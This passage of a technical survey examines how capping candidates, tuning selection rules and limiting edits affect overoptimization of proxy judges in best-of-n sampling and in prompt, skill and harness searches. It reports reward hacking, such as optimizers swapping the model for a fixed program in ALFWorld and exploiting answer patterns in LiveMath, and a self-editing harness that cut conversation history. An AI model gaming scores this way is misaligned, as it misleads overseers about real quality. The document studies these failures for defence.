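∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + n·ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0.

In the worked example, the solution is n = 4.2, which HedgeTune rounds to 4. The algorithm needs the proxy score and true quality of each answer in the sample, but not the model's output probabilities.

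The same idea works for other selection rules. In soft best-of-n, β sets the strength of the preference for high scores, and its best value is the one at which rank and true quality are uncorrelated among the returned answers. If the correlation is positive, a higher β would help, and if it is negative, β is already too high. Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws one candidate plus a Poisson-distributed number of additional ones. The average number of candidates can then be a fraction such as 1.5, which suits very small budgets. If the scores are uniformly distributed, the method's KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same expected proxy score.

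A solution of the equation is not always a peak. Of the four courses that Khalaf and colleagues distinguish, steady improvement and steady decline have no solution, and when quality falls and then rises, the solution is the lowest point. The curve can also have more than one turning point, although they state that it has at most one for any bounded measure of true quality. Suppose Q is 0.3 up to the median, 0.7 up to the 90th percentile, 0.1 up to the 99.9th and 0.8 above that. Quality then rises to 0.49 at three candidates, falls to 0.14 at about 43 and climbs back to 0.54 at 1,000. HedgeTune could stop at either turning point, and neither is the best choice if the company can generate 1,000 candidates. For best-of-n, calculating V(n) for every n in the pool is safer and takes almost no computing time. Solving an equation is more useful for a continuous setting such as β.

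HedgeTune needs labels, which Khalaf and colleagues describe as its main limitation. They suggest getting the labels once, from a stronger language model or from a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. The sample can then reveal only the flaws that the stronger judge doesn't share.

One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy deliberately reversed at the top of its range. Even when only the top 5 percent of scores were misleading, soft best-of-n with the best β gave about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more candidates. A second experiment used small reward models trained on a larger model's preferences, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning n or β again avoided the decline in true reward. When a proxy conflicted with true quality across its whole range, the best setting ignored the scores and returned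 a random answer.

### Changing the selection rule instead

Some researchers think the number of candidates shouldn't need tuning at all. In their view, a good selection rule would let a company add candidates whenever it has the computing power, without any risk of making answers worse. The theoretical case for this comes from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), which constructs an example in which best-of-n falls short of a better system by at least

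0.17 × √n × the judge's root-mean-square error.

With an error of 0.1 and 64 candidates, the shortfall is at least 0.13. The earlier chi-squared bound on the judge's average error under best-of-n also grows as √n, so a better proof could not remove this growth in the worst case.

The remedy in that work is a form of pessimism, a cautious treatment of high scores. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) explains that a candidate's chance of selection grows exponentially with its score in soft best-of-n, but only linearly under the pessimistic rule. Take two candidates with scores of 0.9 and 0.5 and a temperature of 0.1, where a lower temperature means a stronger preference for high scores. The exponential rule picks the first 98 percent of the time, while the linear rule, in the form that paper uses, picks it 62 percent of the time. Even at a temperature near zero, the linear rule favors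 the first by only 9 to 5, so one high score can't dominate the selection, whether it is inflated or deserved.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) consider this method too conservative in practice. Block also co-wrote the 2025 work. They object that the method avoids the decline but, for most models and judges, struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n. A company willing to calibrate n may therefore gain little from the method.

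#### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues adjust the reward model's scores but still pick the answer with the highest score. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features, which are the numbers it computes before producing a score. The network predicts well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unusual ones, so its error indicates how unfamiliar an answer is. They subtract a multiple of this error from the answer's score. Training the network requires questions and ordinary answers but no labels.

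They tested this "caution" penalty with a language model of 3 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and a set of difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The penalty network had seen only grade-school mathematics. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and then at n = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
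|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On grade-school mathematics, the penalty gave a better result at 512 candidates than the reward model alone did at any number. But accuracy with the penalty still declined in all three tests, and on the reasoning tasks it fell 7.5 points between the peak and 512 candidates, so the number of candidates still mattered. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best.

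Yu and colleagues give two examples of the penalty's effect, each from a pool of 1,000 answers. For one problem, the reward model's top choice was a long, wrong answer that ignored the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. For another, the penalty moved a short, correct answer in the right format from 976th place to first. Familiarity is a sensible guide when most ordinary answers are acceptable, but it would not help the support company with a flaw that its assistant's ordinary answers already contain.

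The penalty's weight must also be chosen. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy at 512 candidates rose from 71.2 percent with no penalty to 76.0 percent with a weight of 0.4 and 81.0 percent with 0.8, then fell to 79.8 percent when only the penalty counted. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 gave similar results, so the weight does not need to be exact. But Yu and colleagues expect the best weight to differ between tasks and judges, and finding it requires labeled answers.

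#### Choosing at random from the top

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-n by measuring its win rate, which is how often the chosen answer is better than an ordinary one, instead of its average score. They argue that people usually compare answers rather than score them, so an average score may not mean much. They prove that best-of-n with a well-tuned n has a win rate as good as any selection rule can achieve in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor.

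The choice of measure affects the conclusion because a win rate doesn't measure how much worse the losing answer is. For the support company, promising a refund the customer can't have would count the same as slightly clumsy wording. This problem disappears if answers are either right or wrong, and the 2025 work also found tuned best-of-n to be optimal in that case. The guarantee is weak for ordinary judges, because one of its terms is roughly n times the share of pairs that the judge orders wrongly. If the judge gets one pair in four wrong, this term reaches about 1 at four candidates. A loss in win rate can never exceed 1, so the guarantee then rules nothing out.

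In Sriraman and Block's analysis, best-of-n deteriorates when n is too large, so they propose a variant that draws N candidates and returns a random one from the best N/M. With 64 candidates and M = 8, it picks at random from the top eight. As N grows, the variant becomes the quantilizer described earlier, with q = 1/M. M sets the limit on how much likelier the variant can make any answer, so the guaranteed win rate does not decline with N.

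The value of M, rather than n, must now be correct. The values below come from applying three rules to the worked example. The second and third rules choose from a very large pool, and the second weights an answer at rank u by e^(βu).

| Rule | Best setting | Quality at best setting | Quality at a setting of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n = 4 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Soft selection by rank | β = 5 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
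| Random choice from the top 1/M | M = 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

A random choice from the top half does best here because it fully uses the step at the median and returns a flawed answer only 4 percent of the time. With M = 32, it does worse than best-of-32, and drawing more candidates would not help. Sriraman and Block acknowledge that M needs tuning and expect best-of-n to remain the usual method where people don't need to raise the number of candidates freely.

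#### Adapting to each question

Hsu and colleagues try to choose the degree of pessimism separately for each question. Their method, Best-of-Tails, looks at how closely the highest scores crowd together near the maximum possible score. If many answers score near the maximum, it uses something close to the linear rule, because small differences between such scores are unreliable. If high scores are rare, it moves toward the exponential rule so as not to miss an outstanding answer. (They call the crowded case "heavy-tailed", but this describes the scores, not the judge's errors, and has nothing to do with the huge errors discussed above.)

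The rules were compared on mathematics and multiple-choice questions with up to 1,024 candidates. As the number of candidates grew, true quality under best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically rose and then fell, while the linear rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher peak quality than the linear rule and avoided the later decline. Results were similar on general instructions, where scores from a separate reward model served as the true quality.

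The method adapts without labels, but it has more settings than the rules it replaces: a temperature, the number of top scores to examine, and a pivot that separates crowded scores from sparse ones. Hsu and colleagues say that the last two need validation. The objection to using scores alone applies here too, since scores can crowd near the maximum whether the answers are right or wrong. Evidence from robotics is also discouraging for any fixed degree of softness. Khattar and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested soft best-of-n with 75 candidate actions and found only a modest benefit, and no single β was best on both performance measures for every type of error.

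Best-of-Tails also needs more candidates than many companies would draw. Hsu and colleagues warn that its estimate of crowding can be noisy with fewer than 50 candidates per question. With only sixteen, the support company would be adjusting its selection rule largely by chance, so it would do better to grade a pool and set a cap.

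## Limiting how many prompts or pipelines are evaluated

Best-of-n selects a new response for every question. When the support company optimizes the assistant's prompt, its harness or a skill document (written procedures that an agent reads before it starts a task), it instead selects one version and uses it for all future customers. The simplest budget for such a search is the number of versions the company may evaluate.

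The search compares versions by their scores on a validation set, a sample of tasks that the company reserves for this purpose. A version that is no better than the others can win by luck, because these tasks happen to suit it or the model's random choices turn out well. It can also win by exploiting a flaw in the metric, such as the judge's tendency to overrate long apologies. A lucky version loses its advantage when the company tries it on new tasks, but an exploit keeps working as long as the same judge does the grading. A cap on the number of candidates limits the effect of luck by a predictable amount. It gives much less protection against exploits, because a search can find one in its first few attempts.

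### How much of a winning score is luck

Suppose the company compares 32 pipelines that each handle 60 percent of tasks correctly. On 60 validation tasks, the standard deviation of one pipeline's score is √(0.6 × 0.4/60), or 6.3 percentage points. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 73 percent, 13 points above its true accuracy. With 600 tasks, the standard deviation is 2 points and the winner's score is about 4 points too high.

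This calculation assumes that each pipeline's luck is independent. Pipelines that face the same tasks share some of their luck, since an easy batch raises all their scores together, and shared luck doesn't help one pipeline beat another. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran an unchanged agent repeatedly on three benchmarks and found that it solved most tasks either almost always or almost never. If the 32 pipelines were near-copies of one another and their tasks were as predictable as those, the 13 points would shrink to between 5 and 9.

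There is also a bound that doesn't need independence between pipelines. For one pipeline and m independently drawn tasks, Hoeffding's inequality says that the score exceeds the true accuracy by t or more with probability at most e^(−2mt²). With k pipelines, the probability that at least one score is this far off is at most k times as large. Setting k·e^(−2mt²) equal to an acceptable error probability δ and solving for t gives

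t = √((ln k + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

For 32 pipelines, 60 tasks and δ = 0.05, the bound is 23 points. Increasing the number of pipelines to 1,000 raises it only to 29 points, while keeping 32 pipelines and increasing the number of tasks to 600 lowers it to 7. Enlarging the validation set therefore protects against luck much more than lowering the cap on pipelines does.

Luck exaggerates the winner's score, but it doesn't by itself make the winner worse. Suppose the pipelines' true accuracies vary normally around the reference's 60 percent with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 60 tasks, the best-scoring of 32 pipelines looks 14.5 points better than the reference and really is 2.7 points better. Another candidate would slightly raise both figures. In this example, extra candidates reduce the real gain only if they leave fewer tasks for each comparison. If the company can afford 1,920 task runs,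 it could divide them in these ways:

| Candidates | Tasks per candidate | Apparent gain (points) | Real gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 480 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 240 | 6.2 | 2.9 |
| 16 | 120 | 9.5 | 3.0 |
| 32 | 60 | 14.5 | 2.7 |
| 64 | 30 | 22.1 | 2.2 |

Evaluating eight candidates gives almost the same real gain as evaluating sixteen, with a much less exaggerated score. Luck does more harm when most proposals are worse than the reference, because a worse one that scores well by chance can then replace it.

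### Searches that learn from earlier scores

The bound holds only if the company fixes all the candidates before it sees any scores. Most prompt and harness optimizers use the results of earlier candidates to write the next one, so later candidates can overfit the validation set.

An extreme example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose there are 60 yes-or-no tasks and each prompt contains only a random answer key. Every such prompt is right half the time on new tasks, but the best of 32 scores about 63 percent on the validation set by luck. An optimizer with access to the scores can get a higher validation score by trying 31 random keys, flipping every answer in each key that scores below half, and building a 32nd key from the majority answer on each task. This key scores about 72 percent on the validation set, but still only 50 percent on new tasks.

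For a search like this, k has to count every version the search might have tried if the scores had come out differently. If the optimizer learns only whether each version was accepted, 32 rounds can lead to about 2³² versions. Then ln k is 22 instead of 3.5, and the bound rises from 23 to 46 points with 60 tasks and from 7 to 14 with 600. If the optimizer sees exact scores, the bound for 60 tasks exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

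Dwork and colleagues use counting arguments of this kind in their work on reused held-out sets, part of the field of adaptive data analysis. Russo and Zou instead limit the average exaggeration in the winner's score by how much information the choice of winner carries about the validation data. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for comparing two prompts fixed in advance, and note that extending it to a whole search would require such tools.

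Searches usually exploit the validation set much less than the worst case allows, as in the 200-round experiment by Sun and colleagues. The stricter count is a reason for the company to confirm a result on fresh tasks, but it predicts the damage poorly.

### Validation gains that disappear on new tasks

With small validation sets, luck can account for nearly all of the gain reported from a search. Zhou and colleagues tested three published optimizers of skill documents (GEPA, SkillOpt and SkillAdam) with two models on terminal tasks, customer service and business workflows. The validation sets had 30 tasks each, except the one for the terminal benchmark, which had 9. All eighteen searches started from the same hand-written skill, and two returned it unchanged. On new tasks, agents with the other sixteen skills had a success rate 0.1 points higher than agents with the original, and they read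 about 16 percent more input text.

The validation scores had suggested much larger gains. For one of the models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the reported gains from GEPA and SkillOpt were 3 to 17 points. Zhou and colleagues simulated the searches with candidates identical to the starting skill, so any gain could only come from luck. For each of the nine DeepSeek searches, the probability of a simulated gain at least as large as the reported one was between 0.25 and 0.94.

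Part of this luck came from the starting score, not from the number of candidates. The GEPA and SkillOpt searches with DeepSeek measured their gains from the lowest of two or three validation runs of the original skill. When Zhou and colleagues drew the starting score at random instead, the simulated gains averaged only 0.6 to 2.3 tasks. Luck was then unlikely to explain the customer service gains of four and five tasks out of 30. Even so, little of these gains carried over to 75 new tasks, where one of the two skills scored 2.7 points better than the original and the other 0.9 points worse.

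Optimization helped more when the starting skill was poor. With the second model, GPT-6-Luna, Zhou and colleagues also started from a skill that read only "Solve the task." On business workflows, SkillOpt and GEPA raised success on new tasks from 25 percent to 43 and 44 percent, about as high as when they started from the hand-written skill. Each optimizer's entire gain came from a single rewrite, and further rewrites of it scored no higher in validation. A cap of a few candidates would not have reduced these gains, provided it was high enough to include the successful rewrite.

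### How results change with the budget

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) varied the evaluation budget of a harness search. A coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the harness of a second agent, which ran GPT-4.1 mini. The budget allowed the coding agent 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 evaluation rounds, each of which ran the second agent on a whole set of tasks. The researchers repeated the search three times for each combination of budget and benchmark, and ran the winning version again to get its final score.

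| Benchmark | Tasks for choosing the winner | Tasks for the final score | Result from 2 to 32 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (multi-step research questions) | 87 | The same 87 | 0.119 at 2 rounds, 0.195 at 8, level to 16, 0.170 at 32 |
| TAU-Bench Retail (customer service) | 20 | 115 | Rose throughout, from 0.412 to 0.528 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 98 training tasks | 100 | Flat, between 0.600 and 0.630 |
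| MATH (competition mathematics) | 60 | 486 | Flat, between 0.890 and 0.897 |

On a fifth benchmark, with short factual questions, the score also depended on the budget but did not rise throughout.

The GAIA results rise and then fall, as they would under overoptimization, but the evidence for the fall is weak. The fall is 0.025, or about two of the 87 tasks, while the standard error of the difference between two three-run averages would be about 0.034 if the runs were independent. The earlier rise of 0.076 is more than twice its standard error, so it is more likely to be real.

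GAIA also had no separate test set. Ursekar and colleagues chose and measured the winner on the same 87 tasks, so a version that suited those tasks by chance would have kept its advantage in the final score. Overfitting to the validation tasks would therefore tend to hide a decline rather than cause one. The researchers attribute the decline to late proposals, which increasingly changed only the prompt. But the search returns the best version it has found, so poor late proposals can lower the result only if one of them wins by luck.

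The rise on customer service is better supported, because it is about three standard errors and the researchers measured it on new tasks. The search chose the winner on only 20 tasks, so the rise fits the earlier calculation that extra candidates can help even when selection is noisy. Stopping at eight rounds, the budget in the study's main experiments, would have given up part of the gain. For GPQA and MATH, Ursekar and colleagues conclude that the limit was the second agent's model, not the number of evaluations.

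One of their MATH runs from the main experiments is a good example of selection luck. Its validation score rose from 0.78 to 0.92 on 60 tasks, but its score on the 486 test tasks showed no such gain. The unoptimized agent averages 0.87 on the test tasks, so the run's starting validation score was probably low by chance and its final one high by chance.

Prompt searches can level off after far fewer evaluations. Liu and colleagues count single model calls, where testing one prompt on one task is one call. Their optimizer, BudgetAPO, first spends 16 calls on measuring how much scores vary between tasks. It then uses between 10 and 30 tasks for every comparison, with more tasks when scores vary more. With 250 calls and two new prompts per round, comparisons on 10 tasks allow 11 rounds, while comparisons on 25 tasks allow only 4. The average scores on seven benchmarks, with the open model GPT-OSS-20B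 answering, were as follows:

| Optimizer | 100 calls | 150 calls | 250 calls | 350 calls | 500 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BudgetAPO | 64.9 | 67.0 | 65.2 | 66.4 | 65.2 |
| GEPA | 59.2 | 59.3 | 60.1 | 64.3 | 65.1 |

BudgetAPO's score showed no clear trend after 150 calls. With a second model, it stayed between 71 and 72 from 250 to 1,000 calls. GEPA improved abruptly at 350 calls because its first validation pass takes up to 300. A budget of 250 calls can run out during that pass, and across five models, GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86 percent of runs with that budget.

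The scores that guided BudgetAPO's search were only a rough measure of prompt quality. Liu and colleagues compared each prompt's score during the search with its score on test tasks, and the median rank correlation was 0.20, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The chosen prompt still beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points.

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, report a much larger benefit from a bigger budget. Their agents passed 12.5 percent of trials without any skill, 47.5 percent when the search could create one candidate skill, and 82.5 percent when it could create eight. But they ran this test only on tasks where their default budget of four had already improved results substantially. The figures show how much a larger budget can add where the search is known to work, but they don't measure how common such tasks are.

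### Exploits that a small budget still finds

In *AGL-SKILL*, Tsui, Zhang and Yang (2026) gave coding agents 5, 10 or 25 dollars to improve another agent. Raising the budget from 5 to 25 dollars made little difference. Runs with the larger budget won two-thirds of the comparisons, by an average of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A quarter of the coding agents given 25 dollars stopped with more than a fifth of the money unspent.

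On two of the five benchmarks, most of the gain came from shortcuts. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, almost every optimizer replaced the language model with a fixed program that chose the actions, and the average score rose from 0.58 to nearly 1.00. In LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, most optimizers found patterns in the answer options that let the agent answer some questions without calling the model. The average score rose from 0.26 to 0.65, about twice the best published result. Tsui and colleagues acknowledge that these shortcuts raise the score without making the agent better in general.

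These scores came from held-out tasks, but those tasks had the same regularities as the old ones, so the shortcuts worked on them too. A fresh sample from the same benchmark could not have exposed the problem. The optimizers found the same solutions about as often with $5 as with $25, and they typically tested their edits only a few times. A cap low enough to prevent the shortcuts would probably have prevented most useful changes too.

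A cap works better against exploits that turn up at random. In the earlier example, where one independently drawn prompt in a hundred promised false refunds, drawing four prompts instead of 40 reduces the chance of including such a prompt from about a third to 4 percent. A cap helps less against an optimizer that reads the agent's failures and the grading results, because it can use them to find the flaw in a few attempts.

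### Choosing the number of candidates

The support company can avoid the stricter count for adaptive searches by keeping three separate sets of tasks, as Wang and colleagues do. After the optimizer has finished with the first set, the company fixes a list of finalists and compares them on the second. Because the optimizer has never seen the second set, k is the number of finalists. The company uses the third set for the final measurement.

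How many finalists the second set can support depends on its size and on the smallest gain the company cares about. The company can work this out in four steps:

1. Choose the smallest gain, g, that would justify replacing the current assistant. A gain of one point may not be worth a longer prompt that costs more to run.
2. Run the current assistant several times on the second set and use its average score as the starting point, to avoid measuring gains from an unlucky run.
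3. Estimate v, the variance of the difference between two versions' results on the same task. For pass-or-fail tasks, this is roughly the share of tasks that one version passes and the other fails. Zhou and colleagues found that even two runs of an unchanged agent disagreed on about 4 to 16 percent of tasks.
4. Find the largest k for which (z + 0.84) × √(v/m) is no more than g. Here m is the number of tasks, and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 0.05/k.

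The company accepts the winner only if it beats the current assistant by at least z × √(v/m). If none of the finalists is better than the current assistant, the chance of accepting one is then about 5 percent at most. A finalist with a real gain of g passes the threshold about 80 percent of the time. For v = 0.10, the smallest gains that the company can reliably detect are these, in percentage points:

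| Finalists (k) | 60 tasks | 200 tasks | 600 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 4.3 |
| 32 | 15.5 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| 128 | 17.2 | 9.4 | 5.4 |

If a gain of five points matters to the company, 600 tasks are enough for 32 finalists, but 200 are too few even for one. These figures rely on a normal approximation, which is rough for the smallest set. Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee that doesn't need this approximation. If the company accepts any prompt that scores higher than the current one, the guarantee requires 320 tasks for a single comparison with the same v to ensure a less than 5 percent chance of rejecting a prompt that is really five points better.

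Companies with few tasks can require a candidate to win twice before accepting it. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, a rule that accepted any higher score passed 24 to 41 percent of unchanged candidates. Requiring a second win on the same tasks reduced this to between 6 and 17 percent, and kept 55 to 94 percent of the edits that really solved two more tasks. The second win reduces the effect of randomness in the model's outputs, but it doesn't show that the tasks are representative.

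The company can use a pilot to set the limit on the search itself. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) capped spending at 20 dollars per harness search because improvement had leveled off by that amount in early trials. They also recommend several independent searches over one long one, since these explore more varied changes. If the company follows this advice, the winner of each search counts as a finalist.

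None of these steps detects an exploit, because they all rely on the judge's scores. So before the company adopts the winner, experienced employees need to grade a sample of its answers on the third set.

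## Limiting how far a pipeline may be edited

An edit budget limits how much the prompt, skill document or code may change in each version, which a cap on the number of versions does not do. The budget controls behavior only indirectly.

### What counts as an edit

The support company could count edit operations (each of which appends, inserts, replaces or deletes a passage), lines added, tokens changed, or components (such as files) touched. The table shows how much of each limit five changes to the assistant would use. A modified line counts as one added line, and a replaced token counts as one deleted token and one added token.

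| Change | Edit operations | Lines added | Tokens changed | Files touched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the rule "Check the purchase date before promising a refund" | 1 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Replace the whole refund section (40 lines, 600 tokens) | 1 | 40 | up to 1,200 | 1 |
| Move a ten-line paragraph of 200 tokens | 2 | 10 | 400 | 1 |
| Cut a time limit in the code from 60 seconds to 6 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
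| Correct the company's name in 30 places | 30 | 30 | 60 | 5 |

None of these counts measures an edit's effect on customers. Correcting the name is harmless, yet it takes the most edit operations and changes the most files. Deleting the rule about purchase dates could be expensive, but it doesn't count toward a limit on added lines. The company can fix this by counting deleted lines too. Token counts, unlike operation counts, reflect the length of a replaced passage, but removing the word "not" from a rule can reverse its meaning while changing only one token.

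An edit's effect also depends on where it is made. *SkillGrad* (Wang, Lan et al., 2026) describes a skill as having three layers: a description that determines when the agent uses it, a main text that the agent always reads when it does, and additional files that it opens only when they seem relevant. Ten words added to the main text affect every task that uses the skill, but the agent may never read them if they are in an additional file. A company that counts components could therefore set a stricter limit on edits to the first two layers.

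### A limit on edits per step

SkillOpt, one of the skill optimizers that Zhou and colleagues tested, limits edit operations. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *SkillOpt*, describe each step of the method as follows:

1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, 40 by default, using the current skill document.
2. An optimizer model reads the failed and successful attempts in groups of eight and proposes edits.
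3. The optimizer model merges overlapping proposals, ranks the rest by expected usefulness and keeps only the top few. The maximum starts at four and falls to two during the run, along a cosine curve.
4. The agent attempts a separate set of validation tasks with the edited document. SkillOpt adopts the new version only if its score is strictly higher.

With GPT-5.5 as both agent and optimizer, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.8 without a skill to 82.3. Hand-written skills averaged about 74.

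Few updates passed the validation test, but they could be large. Each run on the six benchmarks adopted one to four updates, and the final documents were 2.5 to 53 times as long as the initial ones. On one benchmark, the document grew from 145 to 883 tokens with a single adopted update. The limit also has exceptions. From the second pass through the training tasks onward, the optimizer model can rewrite a protected block of general guidance, and this does not count toward the limit. In an alternative mode, the limit applies to the number of suggestions, and the optimizer model then uses them to rewrite the whole document.

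Yang and colleagues compared limits of 1 to 16 edits per step on trivia questions (SearchQA), spreadsheet tasks and the mathematics questions of LiveMath. In a separate comparison, they removed the limit. The scores on test tasks were as follows:

| Limit per step | SearchQA | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.5 | 77.5 | 62.1 |
| 2 | 86.7 | 77.5 | 60.5 |
| 4 | 86.5 | 78.2 | 56.5 |
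| 8 | 87.0 | 73.6 | 66.9 |
| 16 | 86.8 | 78.2 | 65.3 |
| 4 (default, separate comparison) | 87.1 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| No limit (separate comparison) | 84.6 | 75.7 | 57.3 |

The paper concludes that any moderate limit does better than rewriting without one. The default run did beat the run without a limit on all three benchmarks, by 2.5, 1.8 and, on LiveMath, 4.0 points. But the table contains two results for the same nominal limit of four, and on LiveMath these differ by 4.8 points, more than the apparent gain from having a limit. The run without a limit scored slightly higher than the lower of the two. The LiveMath test set has about 124 questions, so the 4.0-point difference comes from five questions. The validation set used to decide which updates to adopt had only about 18 questions under the same data split.

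The evidence from the other benchmarks is not much stronger. On spreadsheets, the run with a limit of eight did worse than the run without a limit. On SearchQA, every run with a limit did better than the run without one, but the smallest lead was only 0.9 points. There is also no sign of a peak budget, since the loosest limit, 16 edits, had the highest average over the three benchmarks. The declining schedule did not clearly help either, since a constant limit of four scored 87.3, 80.7 and 62.1, slightly better than the default on all three.

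Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, limit edits partly for a different reason. If a candidate combines many changes, a higher score doesn't show which of them helped. Over the 20 to 40 rounds of a harness search, their limit falls from three or four edits per candidate to one. After a search on legal tasks, the harness averaged 43.6 on three other workplace benchmarks, compared with 39.7 for the starting harness. When the search ran without the edit limit and two other rules about what to propose, the average was 41.9. The experiment removed all three rules together, so it doesn't show how much of the 1.7-point difference came from the edit limit.

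### Line caps for a harness that rewrites itself

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) limits how many lines of code a model may add to the harness it runs on. The model solves 60 tasks from five benchmarks, reads the records of its attempts and edits the harness. Four models did this for five rounds, starting from a 49-line program. Each could add at most 500, 441, 300, 159 and 100 lines in successive rounds. Deleted lines and the notes the model kept for later rounds did not count. Unlike SkillOpt, the procedure adopts a new version even if it scores lower, as long as it runs and stays within the limit.

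Xu introduced the cap after exploratory runs without one. In one of these, GPT-5.6 Sol expanded the harness from 49 to 1,210 lines in five rounds, and it still added 232 lines in the fourth. The harnesses also accumulated rules that held only for individual tasks. With the cap, average scores on held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks changed as follows:

| Model | Starting harness | After five rounds | Change (95% interval) | Lines added in round 1 (limit 500) |
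|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) | 498 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (three runs) | 55.7 | 60.6 | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) | 262 (first run) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) | 496 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) | 130 |

These results are for the whole procedure. Xu did not test the design choices separately, so neither the results nor the appendix isolates the effect of the cap. The two GPT models stayed below their limits. In its first capped run, GPT-5.6 Sol added 262, 91, 54, 32 and 20 lines, so the cap never forced it to stop, although its instructions stated the limit and may have led it to add less code. That run ended with 430 lines, compared with 1,210 in an earlier run without a cap, but the uncapped run also used a higher reasoning setting, at which the model adds more code.

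The model that added the fewest lines in the first round, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the most damage. Its code shortened the conversation history when it became too long, and could delete the user's requests. Runs then took longer because the model in those runs lacked information, but Luna concluded that the model was repeating useless attempts. Over the next three rounds, Luna cut the amount of history kept from 480,000 to 48,000 characters, adding at most 28 lines per round. The share of runs that timed out rose from 6 to 31 percent.

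### How much choice five edits allow

An edit limit can restrict overfitting because it limits the number of possible final versions. Suppose the company allows five edits to its prompt, and each edit replaces any one of 200 passages with any one of 1,000 alternatives. A single edit then has 200,000 possible forms, and five edits have 200,000⁵, or about 2⁸⁸. Choosing one of these combinations takes 88 bits of information. (Ignoring the order of the edits reduces this to about 81.)

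The bound from the previous section was t = √((ln k + ln(1/δ))/(2m)), with k versions, m validation tasks and an error probability of δ. If k includes every version that the limit permits, the bound holds for all of them at once, so it doesn't matter how the optimizer used earlier scores. The company only has to fix the original prompt and the lists of passages and alternatives without looking at the validation tasks. For five edits, ln k is 61. With 200 tasks and δ = 0.05, the bound is √(64/400), so the validation score could exceed the true accuracy by 40 points. In percentage points, the bound for other limits is as follows:

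| Edits allowed | Bits of choice | 200 tasks | 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 19 | 6 |
| 2 | 35 | 26 | 8 |
| 5 | 88 | 40 | 13 |
| 20 | 352 | 79 | 25 |

Real edits allow far more choice than this. If each of the five edits can insert any ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the total is about 870 bits. The bound is then 39 points with 2,000 tasks, and too loose to guarantee anything with 200. As with the candidate counts in the previous section, actual overfitting is usually much smaller than the bound.

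Part of the problem is that the count gives every string of ten tokens equal weight, although most are gibberish that no optimizer would propose. A PAC-Bayes bound can give more weight to plausible text. For a single chosen prompt, it essentially replaces ln k with ln(1/P), where P is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt. The company must choose this model, and anything the model conditions on, without using the validation tasks. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, derived such bounds for image classification prompts. With plenty of data, the bounds were often within a few percentage points of the true error.

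Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried this with only 150 to 300 examples of a hate-speech classification task. They first gave the language model a short description of the task, which makes relevant prompts more probable. A search that minimized the bound found the prompt "Is this hate speech?", which had a log-likelihood of −17, an error bound of 0.47 and a test error of 0.11. A search for accuracy alone found a much longer question with a log-likelihood of −83 and a test error of 0.14. Its error bound was 1.63, which is meaningless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so the experiment doesn't show that the more probable prompt is better.

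The support company could use the same idea by having a language model read the original prompt and estimate the probability of each edit. If the company's five edits together had a probability of e⁻³⁰, the bound with 200 tasks would fall from 40 to 29 points. But neither work tests edits to an existing pipeline. The bounds also cover only gains from luck, not gains from exploiting the judge, since an instruction that exploits the judge can be plausible text.

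### Limits per step and limits from the original version

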